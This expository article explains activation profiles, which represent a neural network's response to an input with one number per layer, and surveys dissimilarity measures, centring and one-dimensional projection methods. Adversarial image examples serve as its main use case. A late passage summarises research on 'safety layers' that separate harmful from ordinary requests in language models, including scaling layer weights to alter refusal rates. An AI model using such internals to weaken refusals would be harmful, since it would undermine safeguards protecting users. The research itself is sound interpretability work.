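# One-dimensional activation profiles: describing how a neural network sees an input by one number per layer

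## What an activation profile is and what it is for

An activation profile describes how a neural network responds to one input, using one number for each layer studied. Inputs that produce similar responses in a layer get closer numbers for that layer than inputs that produce very different responses. Plotted from the first layer to the last, the numbers form a line, and a reader can compare the lines of several inputs to see where they converge and diverge. Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021) introduced the method in a preprint, *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, to study images altered to fool an image classifier. Their published evidence consists of two worked cases, one on a small network that reads handwritten digits and one on a larger network that recognizes objects in photographs. Each case follows one image and its altered copy.

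### Layers and activations

A neural network consists of many simple computing units, or neurons, in successive layers. Each unit takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant. In a simplified form of the notation that Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) use in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, unit j computes

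z_j = b_j + Σ_k w_jk · a_k

where a_k is the output of unit k in the previous layer, w_jk is a weight and b_j is the constant. The unit then passes this sum through a simple function. A common choice is max(0, z_j), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and constants. Afterwards they stay fixed, and only the input varies.

A unit's activation is the value it outputs for a given input. The activations of a layer with N units form a vector, or list, of N numbers. In a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, each unit applies the same weights to every small window of the image, so it produces a map of values and the layer produces a stack of maps. One can still read the stack as one long list. Layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. As Rauber and colleagues point out, a layer's activations depend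 only on the learned weights and the previous layer's activations, so each layer holds a new representation of the same input.

These lists are long, and their lengths differ. *A Generic Model for Projection Alignment Applied to Neural Network Visualization* (Cantareira and Paulovich, 2020) records a small digit-reading network whose first layer gives 3,920 values per image (twenty maps of 14 by 14) and whose fourth gives 40. Reading the lists will not show whether two images of a 4 are represented more similarly in the fourth layer than in the first. Subtracting one layer's list from the other's is also meaningless, because most values in the first layer have no counterpart in the fourth, and a unit's position in the list does not indicate its role. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the same difficulty for brain regions and computer models. Comparing their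 activity patterns directly requires a mapping from the units of one system to the units of the other, and such mappings can be hard to establish.

The problem would remain even if the layers had equal widths, because two layers can hold the inputs in the same arrangement but rotated, so that every coordinate differs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) illustrates this with a pair of representations that look much more similar after a 90-degree rotation.

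Rotating a layer's activations or reordering its units does not change the distances between inputs. The distance between the activations for two images in one layer is a single number whether the layer has 40 units or 3,920. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed that such distances are the correct basis for comparing the representations in different networks. The idea is still used, for example in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025), where neuroscientists compared brain recordings with the layers of a convolutional network using the dissimilarities among 24 objects in each. A dissimilarity here is any number that expresses how differently a layer responds to two inputs. Activation profiles also start from dissimilarities.

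### Definition

Let L = (L_1, L_2, ..., L_t) be the selected layers in order, and let X be a set of inputs, of which x_j is one. L_i(x_j) stands for the activations of layer L_i when the network receives x_j, and L_i(X) for the activations of that layer over the whole set. For every layer and every input, the method chooses a scalar p_i(x_j), a single number, such that the distances between these scalars reflect the dissimilarities in L_i(X) as well as possible:

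|p_i(x_j) − p_i(x_k)| ≈ dissimilarity of x_j and x_k in layer L_i

The activation profile of x_j is the array p(x_j) = [p_1(x_j), p_2(x_j), ..., p_t(x_j)], with one entry per selected layer.

A small example shows why the definition can only require an approximation. Suppose a layer has three units, and images A, B and C produce the activations (0, 2, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 1). The straight-line (Euclidean) distance is 1 between A and B, about 4.5 between A and C, and about 4.6 between B and C. Three points on a line can't have these distances, because the longest would have to equal the sum of the other two. Placing B at 0, A at 0.7 and C at 4.9 gives distances of 0.7, 4.2 and 4.9, which are fairly close to the originals and keep A near B and C far from both.

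A mapping of this kind, from many dimensions to few, is a projection. It differs from an average. An image with activations (3, 0, 0) has the same mean activation as A, namely 1, but it lies 3.7 away from A, so a good projection would keep the two apart where possible.

By definition, p_i(x_j) also depends on the other inputs in X, so it can change if X changes. Only the distances between inputs, and which inputs lie near each other, carry information. The number means nothing by itself, because the whole line could be turned upside down without changing any distance. Cantareira and colleagues make the same point about their drawings, where one group of images sits above another only as a by-product of the fitting.

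### How a profile is made

The user first selects a sequence of layers in which the output of each contributes, directly or through other layers, to the input of the next. Two parallel branches cannot go into the same profile, since neither feeds the other. A deep network has too many layers for one drawing, so the user can start with a few layers spread over its whole depth, find where something changes, and then draw the layers in that part of the network.

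The user then runs images through the network and records the activations in the selected layers. The few images under study are the foreground data, and each will get its own line. The rest are background data, a sample of ordinary images that gives context for the positions on those lines. Cantareira and colleagues used 2,000 background images in each of their cases. They report that on small datasets, as few as 1,000 gave profiles similar to those from the complete dataset, but they don't quantify the similarity.

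Comparing two images across layers requires a background of other images. Some earlier tools plotted only the distance between the two images at each layer, but these distances are hard to compare because layers differ in the number and typical size of their values, and a correct rescaling is hard to find. A distance of 3 is large in a layer where most images lie 1 apart and small in a layer where they lie 10 apart. The distance also doesn't show where an image has moved. If an altered 0 moves away from the original, the user will want to know whether it has moved in among the 9s or into empty space, so the 9s have to be on the line too.

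The choice of background examples therefore affects the result, which Cantareira and colleagues name as the main limitation of their approach. For a network that distinguishes a thousand classes, a random sample would fill the line with irrelevant examples, while a sample of only the two classes in question would give too little context to interpret a gap, so they used several related classes.

The software then uses the activations to compare the images within each layer, background and foreground together, and projects them onto a line. Cantareira and colleagues do this with UMAP, a projection method that keeps close neighbours close. They focus mainly on the distances that change from one layer to the next rather than trying to preserve every distance, so they add alignment, a constraint that keeps each input in a similar place across layers unless the data require a move.

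Each selected layer is drawn as a vertical axis, with the axes side by side in layer order. A line connects each foreground image's positions on the axes. The background appears either as bundles of curves coloured by class or as a histogram along each axis. UMAP can also place new images in a projection already fitted to the background, so the user can examine further examples against the same background.

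### What it means for a network to "perceive" an input

Cantareira and colleagues write of a model's "perception" of its inputs, which here means an input's position relative to other inputs in a layer. If a certain handwritten 4 produces activations closer to those of most 9s than to those of most 4s, that layer "perceives" it as more like a 9. Using the word this way does not imply that the model has experiences. Laakso and Cottrell made the same distinction when they suggested that we may be unable to compare experiences but can compare neural representations.

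A profile also does not identify which features of an image determine its position. Finding them requires looking at individual units. *NeuralDivergence*, a tool built by Park, Hohman and Chau (2019), plots the distribution of each unit's activations over whole classes of images. In their example, changing one pixel makes a network label a picture of a cat as a dog, yet in the network's last two layers the picture activates the units quite differently from most pictures of dogs. A profile could show that this picture differs from the pictures of dogs, but not which units account for the difference.

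Even a list of the most strongly affected units would not establish what caused the error, because, as Cantareira and colleagues warn, the units with the greatest differences are not necessarily responsible for the classification. Comparisons by distance have this problem in general. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that they have led researchers to incorrect inferences about mechanism, particularly when comparing primate vision with deep networks. A profile is evidence about how inputs are arranged in each layer, but it does not show how the network arrived at that arrangement.

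### Adversarial examples, the first use

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies it. The attacker changes an input x by applying a perturbation s from a set S of allowed perturbations. S keeps the change small, usually by limiting either the largest change to any single pixel or the overall Euclidean size of the change. Without such a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a 0 with a picture of a 9, and the network would be correct to answer "9".

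These pairs of images suit the method well because the original and its altered copy look alike to a person and are nearly identical as lists of numbers, yet the network labels them differently. Its responses to the two must therefore have separated somewhere between input and output. If the separation is sudden, the two profiles run close together and then split between two layers, at what Cantareira and colleagues call a diverging point. Checking every unit of every layer is impractical in a large network, and the diverging point suggests which layers to examine first. They contrast this with AEVis, an earlier tool by Liu and colleagues that traces the paths of data through a network but marks the dissimilarity at each layer only with dots, which in their view gives limited guidance on where to look.

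The preprint covers only convolutional image classifiers and attacks on a trained network by someone who knows the model in full. It does not cover attacks that corrupt the training data. It tries to explain adversarial examples, whereas other researchers want to detect them. Rezaei's (2026) master's thesis, *Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, also uses hidden activations, but for detection.

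### From maps to lines

The method grew out of two-dimensional maps of hidden activity. Rauber and colleagues recorded a layer's activations for 2,000 test images and used t-SNE, a projection method that mainly preserves which points are close together, to plot each image as a dot. Colouring the dots by class shows how well the layer separates the classes. They also measured this separation as the average share of a dot's six nearest neighbours that belong to its own class. For handwritten digits, in the last of a network's four hidden layers, the share rose from 83.78% before training to 98.36% after it. For photographs of house numbers, the share in a trained network of the same type was 52.78% in the first hidden layer and 67% in the last.

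It would be useful to see such differences between layers in a single picture. Rauber and colleagues tried to show them by joining each image's positions in successive layers into a trail. Both axes of the page were already used to place the images, so they showed depth by brightness, with later layers brighter. The trails overlapped heavily, so they merged similar ones into bundles to make the picture legible.

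Cantareira, Paulovich and Etemad (2020), in *Visualizing Learning Space in Neural Network Hidden Layers*, thought the result was still very cluttered. They fitted a vector field to the trails, a grid of arrows that summarizes how images in each region of the map move from one layer to the next. The field is much easier to read, but it is a kind of average, so images that cross the same region in opposite directions cancel out and leave only faint arrows, and the path of any single image disappears. An extended version by Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020), *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*, put the individual trails back on top of the field and applied the method to 1,000 photographs in six layers of MobileNetV2, a network more than 150 layers deep. The clutter came back as the number of layers grew, and they suggested dividing the trails among several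 pictures.

The 2021 preprint instead uses one dimension per layer, drawing each layer as a vertical line. The horizontal axis can then show depth, so many layers fit side by side in one drawing. A reader can follow an image from left to right without decoding brightness, and can see at each layer how far it lies from its altered copy. This helps the reader find the layer at which two particular images separate, which is not easy to see with either the bundled trails or the arrows.

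Halnaut and colleagues had already drawn networks as rows of vertical axes in 2020, with clusters of inputs on each axis and bands for the inputs that pass from one cluster to another. Cantareira and colleagues objected that the clusters took arbitrary positions at each layer, which would make it hard to compare individual images across the drawing. They could avoid this because Cantareira and Paulovich had already worked out a way to align the two-dimensional maps of different layers, and the same constraint works on a line. A line takes up less space than a map, but images that differ in unrelated ways, which a map could spread out in two directions, have to share it.

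## Measuring how far apart two inputs are within a layer

An activation profile depends on the dissimilarities that go into the projection. These depend on how the user represents each response as a single vector and which formula they choose for comparing two vectors. The background data also matter, because they provide the scale for judging a distance.

### From a layer's response to a vector

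The simplest way to turn a convolutional layer's stack of maps into a vector is to flatten it into one long list. In the digit-reading network that Cantareira and Paulovich used, the first layer's list has 3,920 values. Flattening preserves where in the image each pattern occurred, so two copies of the same 4, one shifted by a few pixels, can be far apart in an early layer even though the layer detects the same strokes in both.

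Pooling replaces each map with one number, such as its mean or maximum, and would reduce those 3,920 values to 20. The shift then matters much less, but so does position in general, which distinguishes a 9, with its loop at the top, from a 6. The mean gives more weight to patterns that cover much of the image, whereas the maximum records a pattern's strongest occurrence, even if it appears only once. Cantareira and colleagues use the maximum when they draw a layer's units as a heatmap.

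Most language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector for every token at every layer. Prompts of different lengths give different numbers of vectors, so the user has to reduce each set to a single vector before comparing them. Many researchers use the last token's vector, because in these models a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt. Others average the vectors of all tokens. *LinguaMap* (2026) uses an average to compare the same prompt in two languages, since a translation rarely has the same number of tokens as the original. Averaging loses some information about word order and gives filler words the same weight as important ones, while the last token's vector may leave out details that don't affect what the model writes next.

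The position of the token can also change which groups appear. In chat models, a template adds fixed text after the user's instruction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that the vectors cluster by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the instruction, and by whether the model refuses it at the last token of the added text. A harmful request that the model is about to answer could therefore be grouped with harmful requests in a profile taken at the first position and with harmless ones in a profile taken at the second.

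### Euclidean, cosine and correlation dissimilarity

Let a and b be the vectors for two inputs in a layer of N units, and let ‖a‖ = √(Σ_k a_k²) be the length, or norm, of a. Three common measures are

Euclidean: √(Σ_k (a_k − b_k)²)

cosine: 1 − (Σ_k a_k b_k) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

correlation: the cosine formula, applied after subtracting from each vector its own mean over the N units

The cosine itself is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, so the cosine dissimilarity runs from 0 to 2. The three measures can disagree about which input is most similar to another. Take a layer with three units and compare three inputs with A = (1, 2, 3):

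| Input | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = (2, 2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.198 | 1.87 |
| C = (4, 8, 10) | 9.70 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| D = (11, 12, 13) | 17.3 | 0.051 | 0 |

B is closest to A by Euclidean distance because each of its values is within 2 of A's. C is closest by cosine because it is nearly a multiple of A. D is closest by correlation because it equals A plus 10 in every unit.

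The choice between Euclidean and cosine dissimilarity depends on whether the overall strength of the response matters. A faint and a bold copy of the same digit may produce the same pattern at different strengths, and cosine would treat them as identical. This helps if strength is irrelevant to the classification, but otherwise it discards relevant information. Correlation is harder to justify because it also ignores any constant added to every unit. Adding a constant usually changes what the next layer computes, because that layer gives each unit a different weight. Rotating the activations also changes correlation, but not the other two measures.

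All three formulas treat every unit alike, including units that have no effect on the output. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, propose a measure without this defect. They ask how much a small adjustment of the network's weights, intended to change the output for input x, would also change the output for x′. For a network in which no two connections share a weight, this leads to a similarity of the form

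Σ_i λ_i(x, x′) · a_i(x) · a_i(x′)

where λ_i is a weight that depends on how strongly the units that receive activation i affect the output for both inputs. If the network multiplies an activation by zero, it drops out of the sum, whereas it would count fully in a Euclidean distance. The sum runs over all layers, however, so it yields one number for a pair of inputs and cannot show at which layer they separate.

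### Why raw distances differ between layers

The Euclidean distance between two inputs depends on how many units a layer has. If two images differ by 0.1 in every unit, their distance is 6.3 in a layer of 3,920 units and 0.63 in a layer of 40, because the sum has more terms in the larger layer. The distance also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling all the activations in a layer doubles every distance, yet the network's outputs would stay exactly the same if the next layer's weights on those activations were halved.

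Cantareira and Paulovich therefore normalise each layer before projecting it. With n inputs whose vectors in the layer are a_1, ..., a_n, they replace each vector a_i with

a_i′ = a_i / m, where m = (1/n) Σ_j ‖a_j‖

so that the average length becomes 1 in every layer. They divide by the mean length rather than the maximum so that a few outliers do not distort the result. If 1,999 inputs have length 10 and one has length 1,000, dividing by the mean leaves the ordinary inputs with a length of about 0.95, while dividing by the maximum would shrink them to 0.01.

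After this step the average distance between two inputs cannot exceed 2, because the distance between two vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths. A single pair can still be much further apart. Dividing the whole layer by one number doesn't change the order of the distances or any of the cosines.

Cosine dissimilarity does not depend on scale, but it does depend on width. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) points out that random vectors become almost perpendicular as the number of dimensions grows. The cosine of two random directions typically lies within about 0.16 of zero in 40 dimensions and within about 0.016 in 3,920. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be unremarkable in a 40-dimensional layer but very unusual in a 3,920-dimensional one.

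### Components that all inputs share

Normalising by length doesn't help if most of that length comes from activation that every input shares. Suppose a layer has three units and four inputs produce the activations (100, 3, 0), (100, −3, 0), (100, 0, 4) and (100, 0, −4). The first unit doesn't distinguish between them. The distance between the first input and the third is 5, but the mean length is about 100, so the normalised distance is only 0.05. Their cosine dissimilarity is about 0.001.

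Centring subtracts each unit's mean over all the inputs, which here leaves (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) in the last two units. The distance between the same two inputs is still 5, but the mean length is now 3.5, so the normalised distance rises to 1.43 and the cosine dissimilarity to 1. Without centring, inputs would appear closer together in a layer just because it had a larger constant. Correlation doesn't solve this, because it subtracts each input's mean over the units rather than each unit's mean over the inputs.

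Cantareira and Paulovich's formula does not include centring. The omission matters even for ordinary image classifiers, because units that output zero for negative sums have a positive mean unless they never respond, so their layers always contain some shared component. Centring does not change which inputs are nearest by Euclidean distance, but it can change which are nearest by cosine.

In transformers the shared component is often very large, so the vectors point in similar directions even for unrelated texts. Researchers call this anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that random pairs of programs have a cosine above 0.94 at every layer of StarEncoder, a model of computer code. The length of the mean vector is above 0.97 times the average length of the vectors. These two figures are consistent, because if all vectors had length 1 and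 their mean had length r, the average cosine would be about r², which is 0.94 for r = 0.97. A typical distance would then be √(2(1 − r²)), or 0.34, about a quarter of the 1.41 expected with no shared component.

The measured similarity of two texts can depend more on how the user summarises each one as a vector than on the texts themselves. *Lost in State Space* (2026) tests ten unrelated sentences on Mamba, a language model that compresses what it has read into a running state. The sentences' final states have an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so they point in almost the same direction. Averaging the model's outputs over tokens instead gives 0.453.

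Part of the effect comes from a few extreme values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every transformer examined so far, a handful of coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical activations. They occur at a single token position and hardly change from one input to another. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), that position is often the start of the text, a full stop or a line break. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that in Qwen3-4B, once such an activation has appeared, the token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input.

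An average over tokens would include this vector, and centring would not fully remove it. If one token has a constant vector of length 1,000, it adds a vector of length 100 to the average of a ten-token prompt and one of length 50 to that of a twenty-token prompt. The two prompts would be 50 apart just because one has more tokens. Leaving that token out of the average avoids the problem.

Speech models can have extreme coordinates too. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) finds that in every layer of a speech model after the input, one coordinate has a mean several orders of magnitude above the next highest. Centring removes such a coordinate if it is constant across inputs, but if it varies a lot, it will still dominate the distances.

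Subtracting the mean is now common in this research. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the practice to Mu and Viswanath, who in 2018 removed the mean and a few of the strongest shared directions from word vectors and got better results on later tasks. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) centre their data before computing every measure they report.

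The effect of centring depends on what one compares. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) recomputes, after centring, a score of how far texts in different languages share neighbourhoods. The score changes by at most 0.010 for single words but by up to 0.127 for sentences represented by averages.

A shared component may still be useful to the model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that anisotropy is not purely a defect and may help a model generalise. This is a reason to be careful about removing the component from the model. But a profile only compares inputs, and a component that is the same for all of them cannot contribute to the comparison.

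### Plotting the distance directly

The simplest profile plots the dissimilarity between two inputs in each layer against depth, and it needs no projection. Liu and colleagues (2018) included such a plot in AEVis, the tool they describe in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. The tool selects the units most critical to a prediction, computes the cosine similarity between the activations of altered images and those of their originals, and draws the average as one dot per layer.

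In their main case, a 101-layer network misclassified an altered picture of a panda as a guenon monkey. They compared 11 altered panda pictures with 11 normal ones. The similarity stayed close to 1 in the early layers, dropped sharply at one layer, which they called a "diverging point", and then kept falling to 0.

The objection of Cantareira and colleagues, that such distances do not show which group an input has approached, holds for the dots, but Cao and colleagues (2020) had replaced them in an extended paper with the same title. Experts had asked to see the altered image alongside normal examples of both its true class and the class the network mistook it for. The new version of AEVis draws three curves, with the altered image between the other two. To test the method, Cao and colleagues also computed for each layer i

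diff(i) = d_i(altered, original) − d_i(altered, target)

where the target is a normal image of the wrong class and d_i measures how differently the layer's maps contribute to the two predictions. If the altered image lies 2 from the original and 6 from the target, the difference is −4. If these distances later become 6 and 2, it is +4. A steady rise therefore means that the image is leaving one class for the other.

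One could use class means in the same way. Let m_c be the mean vector of class c in a layer, and s_c the average distance of its members from m_c. For an input with activation vector a, the ratio ‖a − m_c‖ / s_c is close to 1 when the input is about as far from the mean as a typical member. Width and scale cancel out, so using this ratio resolves the objections about comparing layers and about groups, without any loss from projection.

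Measuring the distances directly requires a separate curve for each class, and a class mean can be misleading if the class consists of two clusters, because the mean may fall in the empty space between them. An activation profile shows all the classes in one drawing and needs no labels to place the inputs. For a question about two known classes, though, the direct distances are simpler and easier to check.

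Researchers also use direct distances to study how language models process harmful requests. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave 100 ordinary and 100 malicious questions to four models trained to refuse malicious ones. They put every question in the same template and recorded the last token's vector. This token was part of the template, so its vector started out identical for every question, and any later difference had to come from the question. They drew 500 random pairs of each type (two ordinary questions, two malicious ones, or one of each) and computed the cosine between each pair's vectors at every layer.

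Because the cosine changes very little at small angles, they also compared the angles themselves. Two vectors 10 degrees apart have a cosine dissimilarity of 0.015, and at 20 degrees it is already 0.060. For each layer they averaged

angle(ordinary, malicious) − angle(ordinary, another ordinary)

The second term is a baseline, since two unrelated ordinary questions also differ. The gap was almost zero in the first layers, widened in the middle of the network and then levelled off. Versions of three of the models from before safety training showed no noticeable gap. Li and colleagues concluded that safety training creates a group of "safety layers" that distinguish malicious questions from ordinary ones.

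They did not rely on the curves to locate these layers exactly, because a cosine discards some of the information in the vectors and an average only approximates how the model treats individual questions. They also multiplied the weights of layers 7 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2, which reduced the number of malicious questions the model tended to answer from 29 to 9. This is better evidence than the gap alone that the layers matter for refusal.

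It is less clear that the gap shows the model recognising harm. The vectors come from the end of the template, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that inputs cluster by whether the model refuses them, so the curves may partly show the model preparing to refuse. Li and colleagues also computed the cosines without centring the vectors, so a strong component shared by all of them could have hidden a smaller gap in the models without safety training.

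*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the comparison with other prompts and again finds that the curves separate after the early layers. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the comparison to models that write out their reasoning before answering, with separate curves for the reasoning and the answer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) replaces the second prompt with a learned direction for harm, so that a rise means the same thing for every input.

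### Choosing the background data

The baseline pairs in these experiments serve the same purpose as background data in an activation profile. Cantareira and colleagues estimated that about 1,000 images are enough, based on informal tests with small training sets such as MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Both have ten classes, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 100 images of each class.

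Their second case uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A random sample of 2,000 images would contain only about two from each class, too few to show where any class lies. They instead used five related classes: king penguin, eagle, golden retriever, giant panda and kelpie (a breed of sheepdog). The image under study was a panda that the network labelled a kelpie after the image was altered, so the sample covered both the true class and the wrong one, along with another dog and two birds for comparison.

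A hand-picked sample can only show movement towards groups it contains. If the altered panda had passed close to the monkeys in some middle layer, this background could not have shown it, and the image would have appeared near whichever of the five classes was closest. One can reduce this risk by including the classes the network ranks highest for either image, or by searching a larger collection for the nearest neighbours of both images in a few layers.

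The background also affects the measurements themselves, because it supplies both the mean length used for normalisation and the mean vector used for centring. If the background contains only animals, whatever the network computes for all animals becomes part of the mean vector, and centring removes it. This makes differences between a panda and a kelpie easier to see. However, an image that lost its general animal features would look like an outlier, and the background would contain no non-animal images to show what it had come to resemble.

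## Placing the inputs on a line

After the user measures the dissimilarities between inputs in a layer, the projection gives each input one position on a line. Projection methods differ in which mismatches between the distances on the line and the dissimilarities in the layer they count, and how heavily. The older methods are simpler than UMAP and show why a line is harder to work with than a plane.

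Suppose a layer has two units, and four inputs produce the activations A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (4, 0) and D = (4, 3). A, B and C lie on a straight line, but D is off that line, at a distance of 3 from C, so no arrangement of the four points on a line can reproduce all six distances between them.

### Principal components and classical scaling

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which the activations vary most. It subtracts the mean vector ā from every activation vector a_i and then finds the vector w of length 1 that maximises

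Σ_i (w · (a_i − ā))²

The position of input i on the line is p_i = w · (a_i − ā), the distance of its activations from the mean along the direction w.

In the example the mean is (2.25, 0.75) and the best direction is about (0.86, 0.50), which slopes upwards because D lies above the other points. The positions along it are −2.32 for A, −1.46 for B, 1.14 for C and 2.64 for D. This first component accounts for about 81% of the variance (15.8 of 19.5), and the points stay in the order A, B, C, D. But the distance between C and D falls from 3 to about 1.5, because the line runs mostly sideways and these two points differ only in height.

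Projecting onto a direction can shorten the distance between two inputs but never lengthen it. Inputs that are far apart on the line are therefore at least that far apart in the layer, but inputs that are close on the line may still differ greatly in some other direction.

PCA needs the activation vectors themselves. Classical multidimensional scaling needs only the dissimilarities, so it also works with cosine dissimilarity or any other measure. Lacasa, Marín-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Scalar embedding of temporal network trajectories*, set out the steps for a single dimension. The method squares the dissimilarities and then centres the resulting table by rows and by columns:

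b_ij = −½ (d_ij² − r_i − r_j + g)

where r_i is the mean of row i of the squared table and g is the mean of the whole table. If the dissimilarities are Euclidean distances, b_ij equals the product (a_i − ā) · (a_j − ā), so the method has recovered the geometry of the centred activations without seeing them. For A and D, for instance, the squared distance is 25, the row means are 10.5 and 13, and the overall mean is 9.75, which gives b = −5.625. Multiplying the centred vectors (−2.25, −0.75) and (1.75, 2.25) gives the same number.

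The method then finds the largest eigenvalue λ of this table and its eigenvector u, and places input i at √λ · u_i. With Euclidean distances, the result is identical to the first principal component, so the four points land where they did before. With other measures, the table can have negative eigenvalues, in which case no set of points in ordinary space has exactly those dissimilarities.

Both methods have one best solution that standard linear algebra finds directly, except in the rare case where two directions tie for the largest variance. Only the sign is arbitrary, since w and −w are equally good and produce mirror images. In *Temporal MDS Plots for Analysis of Multivariate Data*, Jäckle, Fischer and colleagues applied one-dimensional classical scaling to network traffic in successive time windows, and had to flip some windows that came out upside down relative to their neighbours.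 They estimate that the computation takes on the order of n³ steps for n inputs. For 2,000 images that is about 8 billion steps, which a computer can manage. Computing only the first eigenvector takes far fewer.

### Least-squares scaling

Neither method minimises the errors in the distances themselves. Least-squares scaling does. It chooses positions x_1, ..., x_n to minimise the stress

σ = Σ_(i<j) (δ_ij − |x_i − x_j|)²

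where δ_ij is the dissimilarity between inputs i and j. This is the closest of the standard methods to the definition of an activation profile. When there is only one dimension, it is known as unidimensional scaling.

The problem becomes easy once the order of the inputs along the line is known. Then the sign of every x_i − x_j is known too, the absolute values disappear, and the stress is an ordinary quadratic function. Its minimum is at

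t_i = (1/n) (sum of δ_ij over inputs before i − sum of δ_ij over inputs after i)

In the order A, B, C, D, inputs A and B come before C, and D comes after it. The dissimilarities between C and inputs A, B and D are 4, 3 and 3, so C's position is (4 + 3 − 3)/4 = 1. The other positions are −2.50 for A, −1.56 for B and 3.06 for D.

| Pair | Distance in the layer | First principal component | Least squares |
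|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| B–C | 3 | 2.59 | 2.56 |
| C–D | 3 | 1.51 | 2.06 |
| A–C | 4 | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| B–D | 4.24 | 4.10 | 4.62 |
| A–D | 5 | 4.97 | 5.56 |

The least-squares placement has a stress of 1.79, compared with 2.73 for the first principal component. It lowers the stress by spreading the error across pairs, which restores part of the distance between C and D but makes the A–D and B–D distances too long.

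Completing the square shows what remains to be decided. With the positions centred on zero, the stress for a given order equals

σ = Σ_(i<j) δ_ij² − n Σ_i t_i² + n Σ_i (x_i − t_i)²

Setting x_i = t_i removes the last term, and the first term never changes, so the best order is the one with the largest Σ t_i². In the unfinished working paper *Least Squares Unidimensional Scaling*, De Leeuw (2023) credits Defays with the first complete analysis of this result, in 1978. The result separates the problem into finding the best order, which is hard, and calculating the positions, which is trivial.

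There are n! ways to order n inputs, but an order and its reverse give mirror images, so only n!/2 are distinct, or 12 for four inputs. Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022), in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, describe software that tries every order. It takes about 1 second for seven objects, 8 seconds for eight and 75 seconds for nine, and they recommend it only for fewer than ten. Even the best line may not correspond to the quantity the user had in mind. Their example places seven works by Plato on a line according to the rhythm of the sentence endings. Scholars know only that the *Republic* came first and the *Laws* last. The best line ends with the *Laws* but begins with the *Critias*.

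Other exact methods take less computation. Hubert, Arabie and Meulman (2002) compared four approaches in *Linear Unidimensional Scaling in the L2-Norm*, among them dynamic programming, which can guarantee the best solution. Because t_i depends on which inputs come before i but not on their order, the program can store the best result for each subset of inputs and reuse it. Twenty inputs have about a million subsets but more than 10^18 orders. Palubeckis (2013), in *An Improved Exact Algorithm for Least-Squares Unidimensional Scaling*, instead uses branch and bound, which discards groups of orders once it has shown that none of them can be the best.

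None of this makes it feasible to find the best order for 2,000 background images. The number of different orders has more than 5,700 digits, and even the number of subsets has more than 600. For data of this size, the user has to accept a good order without proof that it is the best.

### Why points get stuck on a line

The usual way to fit many inputs is to start from some arrangement and improve it in small steps. The most common method, gradient descent, moves every point a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. On a line, this method has difficulty reordering points, because two points can change their order only by passing through the same position. The difficulty is much less severe in a plane.

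Suppose the four inputs start in the order A, C, B, D. The formula for t_i then gives the positions −2.50, −0.50, −0.06 and 3.06, with a stress of 14.5. B and C are in the wrong order, and swapping them would eventually lower the stress to 1.79. In a plane, B could move around C, but on a line the two must coincide at some point during the swap. Their dissimilarity is 3, so this pair alone then contributes 9 to the stress, and the total is at least 14.9 even if all the other points adjust as well as they can. Gradient descent with small steps never increases the stress, so the stress stays at 14.5.

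A local minimum is an arrangement that no small change can improve. In this example, each of the 12 orders has one, with stress ranging from 1.79 to 31.5, so the final order is the one the user started with.

De Leeuw found similar behavior in three small real datasets. On each, he ran an iterative algorithm from 10,000 random starting orders. The algorithm computes t_i from the current order, sorts the inputs by the result, and repeats until the order no longer changes. It reached the lowest stress in 940 runs for nine vegetables and 559 runs for eight genes, but in only 10 runs for the seven works of Plato. He also started it once from every possible order. For the Plato data, 5,016 of the 5,040 orders were already stopping points, so the algorithm left them unchanged.

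Local minima are usually less of a problem in two dimensions. For similarity ratings of 12 countries, Mair and colleagues obtained a stress of 0.2185 by starting from the classical scaling solution, while the best of 100 random starts reached 0.2178. (They use a normalised version of stress, so these numbers aren't comparable with those for the four points.) Groenen and Heiser also found scaling on a line particularly prone to local minima in *The Tunneling Method for Global Optimization in Multidimensional Scaling*. They report that the local minimum is also the best solution overall when the distances are Euclidean and the scaling uses as many dimensions as the data require.

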